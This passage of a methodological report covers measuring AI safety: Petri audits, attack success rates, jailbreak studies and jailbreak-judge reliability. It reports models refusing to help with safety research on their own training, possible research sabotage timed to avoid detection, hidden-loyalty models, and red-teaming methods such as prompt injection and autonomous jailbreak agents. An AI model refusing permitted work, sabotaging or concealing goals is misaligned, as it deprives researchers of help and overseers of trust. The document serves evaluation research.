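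Results differ even more between tools. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports a harm score of 13.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 under Petri and 82.1 under its own auditor.

Petri can still be useful for comparing models if everything except the target stays the same. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran Petri 2.0 on ordinary models and on versions without their usual refusals, using eight Norwegian scenarios. They required a score to separate the two versions, to depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and to be stable after ten runs. Petri's score for "concerning" behavior passed all three tests. In a random pair of runs, one from each version, the version without refusals would score worse more than 99% of the time. Some of Petri's other dimensions failed, partly because they measure things unrelated to safety.

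Using their own tool, Gautam and colleagues also found that a very strong auditor can be a poor choice for comparing models. It pushed even the safer models' scores toward the bottom of the scale, which erased the differences between them. A developer searching for failures would want that auditor, but a public agency choosing between two models would learn more from a weaker one.

It is also unclear how to count an audit in which the target recognizes the test in some branches but not others. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate figures for the last branch, any branch and the average across branches.

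### What a clean result leaves open

A single transcript can show that a model is capable of misconduct, even if nobody has measured how often it happens. If the toy shop's assistant promises a delivery date that contradicts the information it has, the transcript shows that it can do so in at least one simulated situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents findings of this kind as case studies, including cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Slater and colleagues list this work among the studies that used Petri.

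Researchers still have to read transcripts to check the judge's findings. In the AISI study, the judge flagged a small share of conversations as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the target had a reasonable justification for doing a task less than perfectly. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

The study did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, though it wasn't designed to measure this. Some refusals concerned research that would make models less autonomous, and others concerned the model's own training. Sonnet 4.5 also refused, outside the simulation, to help format text for the study itself. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the refusals weren't just a product of the simulation.

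Finding no sabotage is weaker evidence. Suppose each audit has a 1% chance of producing some behavior. The chance that 111 independent audits all miss it is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%. At 0.1% per audit, the chance of missing it rises to about 89%, though a model in wide use could still show the behavior many times a day.

More audits would help find rare behavior, but not behavior that depends on conditions the auditor never creates. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or only after some trigger they didn't test. Petri also audits one target at a time, so it can miss failures that arise between agents. *A multi agent extension for petri* describes an add-on built to fill that gap.

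Researchers can estimate how much auditors miss by giving them models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained or otherwise altered 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty, that the models don't admit to when asked. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

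## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two be compared?

Researchers usually report the results of an attack as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). They often use this name for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once. The same results might give 1% by the first measure and 60% by the second.

### Attempts and goals

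Suppose the toy shop's tester has ten goals, such as getting the assistant to reveal the discount code or a supplier's prices, and makes ten attempts at each. Twelve of the 100 attempts succeed, so the rate per attempt is 12%. The rate per goal is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. It is 20% if all 12 successes are for the same two goals, and 100% if every goal has at least one success.

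rate per attempt = (successful attempts) / (all attempts)

rate per goal = (goals with at least one success in k attempts) / (all goals)

Here k is the number of attempts allowed at each goal. With one attempt per goal, the two rates are the same.

The rate per attempt is more useful if an attacker gets only one try, perhaps because the shop blocks a customer after the first suspicious message. The rate per goal is more realistic if the attacker can easily try again. In Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, for example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 35% of scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the contest, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights that at least one attack succeeded against every model, which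 is a rate of 100% when counted per model.

Many programs stop working on a goal after the first success, which distorts the success rate per attempt. Suppose attacks on the shop's assistant always succeed for one goal and never for another, with up to ten attempts at each. If the program makes all 20 attempts, ten succeed, or 50%. If it stops at the first success, it makes one attempt at the first goal and ten at the second, and the rate falls to 1 in 11, or 9%.

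### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%. The target is equally safe in both cases, and only the number of attempts has changed.

In practice, some goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose p is 2% for half the goals and zero for the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts now reach about 87% of the first half and none of the second, so the rate per goal is about 43%. More attempts cannot raise it above 50%. For a given average chance, the rate per goal is highest when all goals are equally hard, because repeat successes on the same goal don't increase it.

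Real results show the same gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Much of the resistance left at 100 attempts probably comes from scenarios that were very hard to break.

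An attack with a lower success rate on one attempt can therefore have a higher one after many attempts. Suppose attack A has the uneven chances above, averaging 1%, while attack B has a 0.8% chance on every goal. A is slightly better with one attempt, but after 100 attempts B succeeds on about 55% of the goals and A on 43%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed such a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that trailed another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

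Testing every goal thousands of times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to predict the result from fewer attempts. They assume that the chances of success for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts rises from n to a much larger N, the rate per goal is then approximately:

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

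They estimate the exponent α from the first n attempts. It is smaller when more of the goals are very hard to reach. If an attacker reaches 40% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is about 76%. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts made from the first 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

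The formula implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually reach every goal. If half the goals are out of reach, as in the earlier example, it will overestimate the risk from very large numbers of attempts. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker like the one in PAIR reacts to earlier failures, which can raise or lower its chance of success.

### The conditions for a fair comparison

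Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often draw conclusions that attack success rates can't support. They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the first figure is for survival after two years and the second after three, the figures can't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

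In the conceptual part of their argument, a success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity. To define that quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, what range of goals the test represents, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and access to the target. Two rates are comparable if comparing their underlying quantities would answer the question at hand (conceptual coherence) and if each rate accurately measures its quantity (measurement validity).

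The theoretical part shows how a rate can mislead even when both tests use the same procedure. Let r be the true success rate with one attempt per goal, and f the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is:

measured rate = recall × r + f × (1 − r)

Recall and f can differ between targets. In one of their examples, two targets both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each target's replies correctly. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first target and misses more failures on the second.

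Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined published comparisons and ran new experiments. In one of the published comparisons, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. Their attack collected 392 replies to each request and used the one a scoring model rated highest, while the rival collected only one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would get at least one success in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Huang's attack may still be better, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

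Huang's attack also varied the settings that control how random the target's replies are. To separate the effect of these settings from the effect of extra replies, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. With one reply, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness. Greater randomness lowered the per-reply chance of success for many requests, but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, and those small chances added up over 49 tries.

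Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, allowing each about 50 tries per goal. The best succeeded on 88% of goals against Llama 2 7B, and most of the others on less than 60%. Their baseline, which sent each request once with no attack, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, with the model's sampling set to be very random, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent benefit may have come from the extra tries.

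Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect without unusual settings. They sent 50 harmful requests, unmodified, to a Llama 2 model at its software's default randomness. None succeeded with one reply each, but half did with 100 replies each, according to a judge that looked for specific and convincing answers.

### More attempts, or a choice of attacks

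Changing the number of attempts can also reverse how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna. One kept revising its requests and could use up to 25 replies per goal, while the other got only one. The first succeeded on 64% of goals and the second on 32%. When both could use up to five replies, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

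Comparing two attacks at the same number of target replies can still be unfair, because one may use other models to write and check its messages, or do most of its computing before it contacts the target.

A success rate is also ambiguous when a tester tries several attacks on every goal. Suppose the toy shop tries two, and each works on a different half of the goals. The best single attack has a success rate of 50%, but the two together reach every goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers using the term "Top-1" for both calculations. The best single attack's rate may also be too high if the tester chose the attack and measured its rate on the same goals. Testing the chosen attack on new goals would avoid this.

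Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied versions of two types of attack, one of them PAIR. For both types, the best version missed some goals that other versions reached. A developer who fixed only the failures in the headline result would leave the others unfixed. The paper recommends reporting how typical the headline rate is among all the versions tested, and how many more goals the other versions reach.

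### Goals, success criteria and the target's settings

A success rate depends on whether the goals are harmful. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on requests about political activities and took this as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were breaking OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the policy and found that complying with one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something, so a "yes" might count as a successful attack even though the model had done nothing wrong.

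Categories of harm are also hard to compare, because one may contain easier requests than another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If the goals instead matched the requests real users make, the rates would at least show which failures are most common in use.

An average success rate gives every goal the same weight, regardless of severity. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes attempts to use prompt injection to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet perform five tasks. These ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts, but rates for individual tasks differed greatly. A low rate on a theft task may matter more than a high rate on the harmless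 email.

The definition of a success can change the result as much as the attack does. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unmodified requests 100 times, the success rate was 100% if any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. It was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with the judge that checked for specific and convincing answers. Some of the replies without a refusal were incoherent. Repeated attempts magnify a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, those errors alone would produce a success rate per goal of about 63% after 100 attempts.

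Attack success rates also depend on the target's setup, so a rate for "Claude Opus 4.6" means little without details of the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface and could reason at length, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

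A low rate may also mean only that the attacks were old. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AISI then developed new attacks for the model being tested, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had set aside. If one model faces attacks adapted to it and another faces only old ones, the difference in their rates is weak evidence of which is safer.

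### How 97% and 3% can come from the same study

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) reported a success rate of 97.14%. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Each attacker pursued 70 harmful goals against each of nine targets in ten-round conversations, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies from the targets.

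Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. The top score was for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to carry out the harmful request. The headline figure counts a goal as reached if any attacker got the top score from any target, which happened for 68 of the 70 goals. Each goal had 36 conversations in which this could happen. Other ways of counting give very different results:

| What counts as a success | Conversations per goal | Share of goals |
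|---|---|---|
| Any attacker succeeds against any target | 36 | 97.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 succeeds against any target | 9 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini succeeds against any target | 9 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeds against any target | 9 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B succeeds against any target | 9 | 12.86% |
| Any attacker succeeds against DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 90% |
| Any attacker succeeds against GPT-4o | 4 | 61.43% |
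| Any attacker succeeds against Claude 4 Sonnet | 4 | 2.86% |

The share of individual replies with the top score was lower still, ranging from 2.31% for goals about drugs to 7.89% for goals about cybercrime.

The 97.14% figure matters to someone who wants to know whether at least one of these chatbots would help with a given request, but it doesn't describe any particular chatbot. DeepSeek-V3 alone accounts for 63 of the 68 goals, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed on only two. Adding a tenth target could raise the figure but not lower it, even if the new target resisted every attack.

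The best attacker also depends on the measure. DeepSeek-R1 reached two more goals than Grok 3 Mini, but Grok's conversations had a higher average harm score, 2.19 against 1.85. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped requesting harmful information after a success, while Grok kept requesting more. Qwen3 235B's low rate reflects its weakness as an attacker more than the targets' resistance, because it often revealed its plans to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker.

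In the first of two control experiments, Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, on 4.28% of the requests, compared with 90% when the attackers were used. The attackers, however, had four conversations of ten rounds for each goal. The study used a setting that minimizes randomness, so sending the same request again would probably have changed little. A closer control would have sent each request many times at ordinary settings.

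The second control gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, an attacker that isn't a reasoning model. Only four of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate, and they see a danger that more capable models will increasingly undermine the safeguards of others. But the control used only one model, which is too few to show that reasoning is necessary. DeepSeek-V3 also had a higher average harm score (0.89) than Qwen3 235B (0.55), which does reason, so reasoning clearly isn't enough to make a model a good attacker.

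They also tested a defense that added a fixed instruction to every message the target received. The instruction was to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought or encouraged something harmful. DeepSeek-R1 attacked the nine targets again on ten randomly chosen goals, and five of its 900 messages drew a reply with the top harm score. The average harm score was 0.86, compared with 1.84 in DeepSeek-R1's main results.

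Five in 900 is about 0.6%, but this is a rate per message, so it can't be compared with DeepSeek-R1's 90% per goal. The rate per goal would be between 10%, if all five successes concerned the same goal, and 50%, if each concerned a different one. The defense still seems to have helped considerably. Hagendorff and colleagues didn't test whether it also made the targets less helpful with legitimate requests.

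The study has other limits. The attackers depended on detailed instructions and didn't appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to attack. Better instructions might have produced higher rates. The researchers couldn't check the accuracy of every harmful reply, and they concede that judging whether someone could act on a reply is subjective. On a sample of 100 replies, however, the judges' average scores closely matched the researchers' own.

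Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their success rate with those of other studies, because definitions of a jailbreak vary and their main experiment never gave the targets the 70 requests word for word. The models in the study are also out of date. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 4 Sonnet several times and reports that Sonnet 5, from June 2026, resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Newer attackers are more capable too, so the old rates can't be used to predict whether a repeat of the study would produce higher or lower ones.

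### What a report should state

Developers differ in how much they disclose, as VentureBeat found when it compared four companies' safety documents in 2026. Anthropic reported prompt-injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra included a rate for 15 attempts.

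Readers can interpret a success rate only if the report states what one attempt consisted of, how many attempts the attacker could make at each goal, when it stopped, and whether the percentage is of attempts or goals. A curve showing the rate per goal at different numbers of attempts is more informative than a single figure. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend listing the other models and tools that the attack used, and testing unmodified requests with the same number of attempts.

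Readers also need to know how the tester chose the goals, what counted as a success, and how the target was set up, including its version, system prompt, tools, filters and randomness. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack.

Small tests need a margin of error. Claude 4 Sonnet's 2.86% means that attacks succeeded on two of 70 goals. If the 70 goals were a random sample of a larger set, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 10%. Repeating the test would show how much the result varies between runs.

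The toy shop could cover most of this in a short paragraph:

"We tested the current version of our assistant with its usual system prompt, filters and settings. The 40 goals covered every type of information on our staff-only list. The attacker made ten attempts at each goal, continuing after any success, and each attempt was a conversation of up to ten rounds. We counted a score of 4 or 5 on our five-point scale as a success. The attacker reached 6 of the 40 goals (15%), and 9 of its 400 attempts succeeded (2.3%). Staff confirmed all nine successes and found no missed successes in 50 other conversations. When we asked directly for the same information, ten times per goal, we reached one goal (2.5%)."

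## How far can the judge model be trusted?

According to the toy shop's report, staff read all nine conversations that the judge had counted as successes and 50 of the others. Researchers seldom do this much checking. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, observes that almost every jailbreak paper relies on an automated judge for its success rate, and that few authors check the judge. A judge can flag a harmless reply (a false alarm), which raises the reported success rate, or pass a real failure (a miss), which lowers it.

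### Precision and recall

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 replies from its assistant, and staff who read them all find 100 real failures. A judge model then scores the same replies:

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless reply | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The judge's flags give a success rate of 12%, but the true rate is 10%.

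A tester who knows the precision and recall can correct the figure. The 80 failures that the judge caught are both a share of everything it flagged and a share of all real failures, so:

flagged rate × precision = true rate × recall

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

For this judge, 12% × 0.67 / 0.80 gives 10%. Two other judges might score the same 1,000 replies quite differently:

| Judge | Real failures flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
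|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 67% | 80% | 12% | 10% |
| B | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30% | 4% | 10% |
| C | 95 | 95 | 50% | 95% | 19% | 10% |

The success rate measured by judge C is almost five times judge B's, although the assistant's replies are identical. A judge with equal precision and recall would give exactly 10%, because its false alarms would balance its misses. It could still be wrong about many individual replies, which would matter to a developer who wanted to train on the flagged ones.

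### Four judges, 596 replies

Gao compared four real judges on 596 replies from the set that the makers of HarmBench used to validate their classifier. Three people had labeled each reply, and Gao took the majority view as the truth. One judge was the HarmBench classifier itself. The others were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted with a short rubric. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the replies (45%) were harmful, and that the judges would have reported these rates:

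| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-3B was a poor judge despite its high precision, because it caught about one failure in 17. Its accuracy, the share of all replies that it labeled correctly, was 57%, but a judge that passed every reply would have scored 55%.

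Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, which caught nearly every failure: its rate drops from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. But Phi-3.5-mini's rate drops from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that this method doesn't correct for low recall, which requires also dividing by recall.

The prompted models might have done better with other instructions, since Gao didn't tune the wording, and larger models might have done better still. The classifier may have had an advantage because its makers assembled the set. Gao also found that attackers can fool both kinds of judge.

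In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) found an even wider range. Switching from one small judge model to another moved one attack's success rate from 6% to 88%. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the judges scored different replies, and their verdicts may not explain the whole gap.

The gap was even wider when one of the judges only checked for standard refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. One attack ranked first under such a judge, with a success rate of 96.0%, but last when a model with a detailed rubric judged the replies, with 2.7%. They read 50 of the replies that this attack had drawn from one target and found that 31 only restated the request.

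### Why a judge can do worse in a real test

The HarmBench classifier judged 90% of Gao's replies correctly but did about as well as a coin toss on another set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,642 human labels for replies from four open-weight models to 100 HarmBench requests. They used five attack methods, ranging from repeating the plain request to using a judge's scores to improve the attack. They compared four judges' verdicts with the human labels.

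The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for every pairing of target and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the judges' thresholds would not have solved the problem. JailJudge, for example, scored a random harmful reply from Llama higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

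Schwinn and colleagues blame three differences between the replies on which developers validate a judge and those it meets in a red-teaming test:

- **Attack:** some attacks push the target into garbled or unusual replies, unlike the harmful text the judge learned to recognize.
- **Model:** each target has its own style, so a judge that does well on one model's replies may misread another's.
- **Subject matter:** subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

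The effect of the request type also depends on the target model. Llama's replies to plain requests were among the hardest to judge, but the larger Gemma's were considerably easier.

"Coin flip" overstates how badly these judges do on a typical reply. People labeled only replies that another judge, a version of StrongReject, had flagged. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal that nearly any judge gets right, and labeling those would have used up the budget. The set therefore consists of harder cases, including StrongReject's false alarms, which similar judges may share. The set also measures precision better than recall, because nobody read the replies that StrongReject had not flagged.

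The paper swaps two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts work out to 22% and 78%. By those counts, more than three-quarters of the labeled replies that StrongReject had flagged were harmless.

Errors on this scale can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place once Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They couldn't also divide by recall, so their corrected rates may be too low. Human raters also found later replies in the attacks no more harmful, on the whole, than earlier ones. The researchers suspect that current attacks mainly get past refusals without making the answers that follow more harmful.

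### How false alarms add up

The attack that fell to last place tries thousands of variations on each request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. This makes false alarms more likely, because one reply wrongly judged harmful is enough to count the goal as reached.

A false-alarm rate of 1% can therefore make a perfectly safe target look weak. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that random errors at that rate give a 39.5% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts at a goal. Even if the shop's assistant never failed, the shop would report that attackers had reached about 16 of its 40 goals.

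In practice, some false alarms are systematic. If a judge always misreads replies about one topic, its errors will affect fewer goals than random errors would, but they will recur when the test is rerun and so look like a stable result.

False alarms can also cause a program to miss real failures if it stops working on a goal at the first flag. If a person later rejects that flag, nobody knows whether the attacker would have succeeded with a few more attempts. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being right, ten flags would include at least one real failure about 92% of the time. Staff could read the flagged replies until they found a real failure, which takes much less time than reading every reply.

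Nguyen and colleagues did a similar informal check by reading the replies to the plain requests they had sent 100 times each. They found a success rate of about 42%, close to the 50% from the strictest of their three judges.

### Compliance and real harm

Suppose the shop's assistant agrees to reveal the discount code and says it is "strawberry," when the real code is "marmalade." The assistant has complied with a forbidden request, but the customer hasn't learned the code. A judge model will count this as a failure by the assistant if it scores only compliance, but not if it checks the answer against the real code.

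Both verdicts can be useful. From the first, the shop would learn that its safeguard had failed, and the next answer might be accurate. The second is a closer measure of the actual damage. Schwinn and colleagues asked their labelers to rate compliance, so a reply containing code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. Their estimates of judges' false alarms would probably be higher if replies also had to be accurate to count as harmful.

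In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreaks that only appear to succeed into replies that are unrelated to the request, replies that are incoherent, and replies whose instructions are wrong or impractical. But accuracy isn't relevant to every kind of harm. An abusive message, for example, is harmful whether or not anything in it is true.

Checking dangerous instructions for accuracy takes expertise, and nobody can safely test them by following them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but the models' accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

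A jailbroken model may still be useful, however, because the loss in performance has shrunk as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but that of the more capable Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a leading model's answers much worse.

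### Checking a sample by hand

A tester can estimate a judge's precision by having people read some of the replies it flagged. Estimating recall takes more work because people also have to search the replies it passed, where failures may be rare.

The shop's staff read 50 of the 391 conversations that the judge had passed and found no missed failures. But if about 23 of the 391 (6%) had been missed failures, a random sample of 50 would still have contained none about 5% of the time, so the check can't firmly rule out that many. The judge caught nine failures, so if it missed another 23, its recall would be only 28%.

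The labelers need a clear definition of failure, since a judge and a person who disagree may be using different definitions. People also make mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 labeling assignments completed by outside workers and agreed with the workers 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Precision depends on how common failures are, so a tester can't safely reuse it from one test to another. Suppose the shop improves its assistant, and only 10 of the next 1,000 replies are real failures. Judge A still catches 80% of failures and flags 4.4% of harmless replies. It now flags 8 real failures and 44 harmless replies, so its precision falls from 67% to 15%. The reported rate is 5.2%, more than five times the true rate, and a tester who corrected it with the old precision would get 4.3%.

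Another version of the correction avoids this by using the false-alarm rate f, the share of harmless replies that the judge flags:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (recall − f)

For the improved assistant, (5.2% − 4.4%) / (80% − 4.4%) gives about 1%, which is correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which dates from 1978 and is also used for medical screening tests. They show that with an imperfect judge, the measured rate tends to be too high when the true rate is low, and too low when the true rate is high. In one of their examples, adapted here to failures, a judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 30% of the other replies, and flags 30% of replies overall. The corrected failure rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. They calculate that a tester would need about 200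 human-labeled replies to get a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points.

The correction becomes unreliable when a judge flags harmless replies nearly as often as real failures. With a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. In a test on biology questions, the gap between one judge's recall and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Reusing error rates on these questions led to a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate. Fiedler studied the marking of exam answers, but Schwinn and colleagues found that safety judges' accuracy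 also varies between targets. A fair comparison of two targets therefore needs a labeled sample from each.

### Adding judges from different developers

ADVERSA's three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made about 336 judgments. They often disagreed over how to score refusals, and they differed in how often they gave a 3, the score for a partial answer. Owiredu-Ashley writes that some individual scores would have produced a false alarm or a miss if they had been used instead of the median. But nobody labeled the replies by hand, so when two judges outvoted the third, readers can't tell from the logs which side was right. The experiment was also too small to show whether any judge favored its own model's replies.

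How much extra judges help depends on how many mistakes they share. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common estimate of the number of independent votes is:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. At those levels, three judges from one family would count as about 1.5 independent votes and three from different families as about 1.8, so using judges from different developers helps a little.

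Evidence is mixed on whether a panel of judges beats its best member. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes but did better together than any one of them alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time on one set of language tasks, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets, the best member was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time on the first set. Neither study was about safety, and a tester can't identify the best judge without human labels.

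Safety judges often disagree. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts with human labels and found that Llama Guard flagged many harmless replies, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged fewer but matched the human labels less often. Judges that agree may still be wrong. On some requests, Schwinn and colleagues' four judges were almost unanimous and consistently contradicted the human labels. Testers can use disagreement to decide which replies people should read, but it won't reveal mistakes that all the judges make.

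Davis and colleagues instead changed the judge's task. In their method, a model sees only the target's reply and writes the request that the reply would answer, which it can't do if the reply is a plain refusal. A model also writes five decoys, which are requests for something slightly different. It then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and chooses the one that matches the original goal, or neither. The reply counts as a failure only if the reconstruction is chosen in most of the comparisons. If the shop's assistant states the code word, the reconstruction might be "tell me the staff discount code," which would be chosen over a decoy such as "tell me who qualifies for the staff discount."

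For the attack whose reported success rate had ranged from 6% to 88%, this method narrowed the range to 36–48%. It almost never counted a refusal as a successful attack, but it missed many attacks that had succeeded, because some replies that did what the attacker wanted revealed too little about the request. A developer could use it to avoid exaggerating an attack's success, but Davis and colleagues warn against relying on it alone to certify that a model is safe.

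### Choosing tests that are easier to judge

Schwinn and colleagues also released ReliableBench, a set of 41 of their 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). They chose the requests using the same labels they used to calculate the 70%, so accuracy on new replies may be lower. The set also leaves out the harms that judges are worst at recognizing, so a model could do well on it and still fail often in those areas.

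Their other new set, JudgeStressTest, tests judges on 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labeled correctly. To check that these replies were hard for judges in general, the researchers used three judges to select difficult replies and tested the fourth on them. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on replies that the other three had all misjudged. A new judge's score on this set would show whether it shares the older judges' weaknesses, but not how accurate it is on ordinary replies.

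Questions with known answers, like those Nikolić and colleagues used, remove most of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. But the models in that test had been specially trained to refuse questions on harmless topics. A jailbreak that gets past those refusals may not work on the safeguards a developer builds against real harm.

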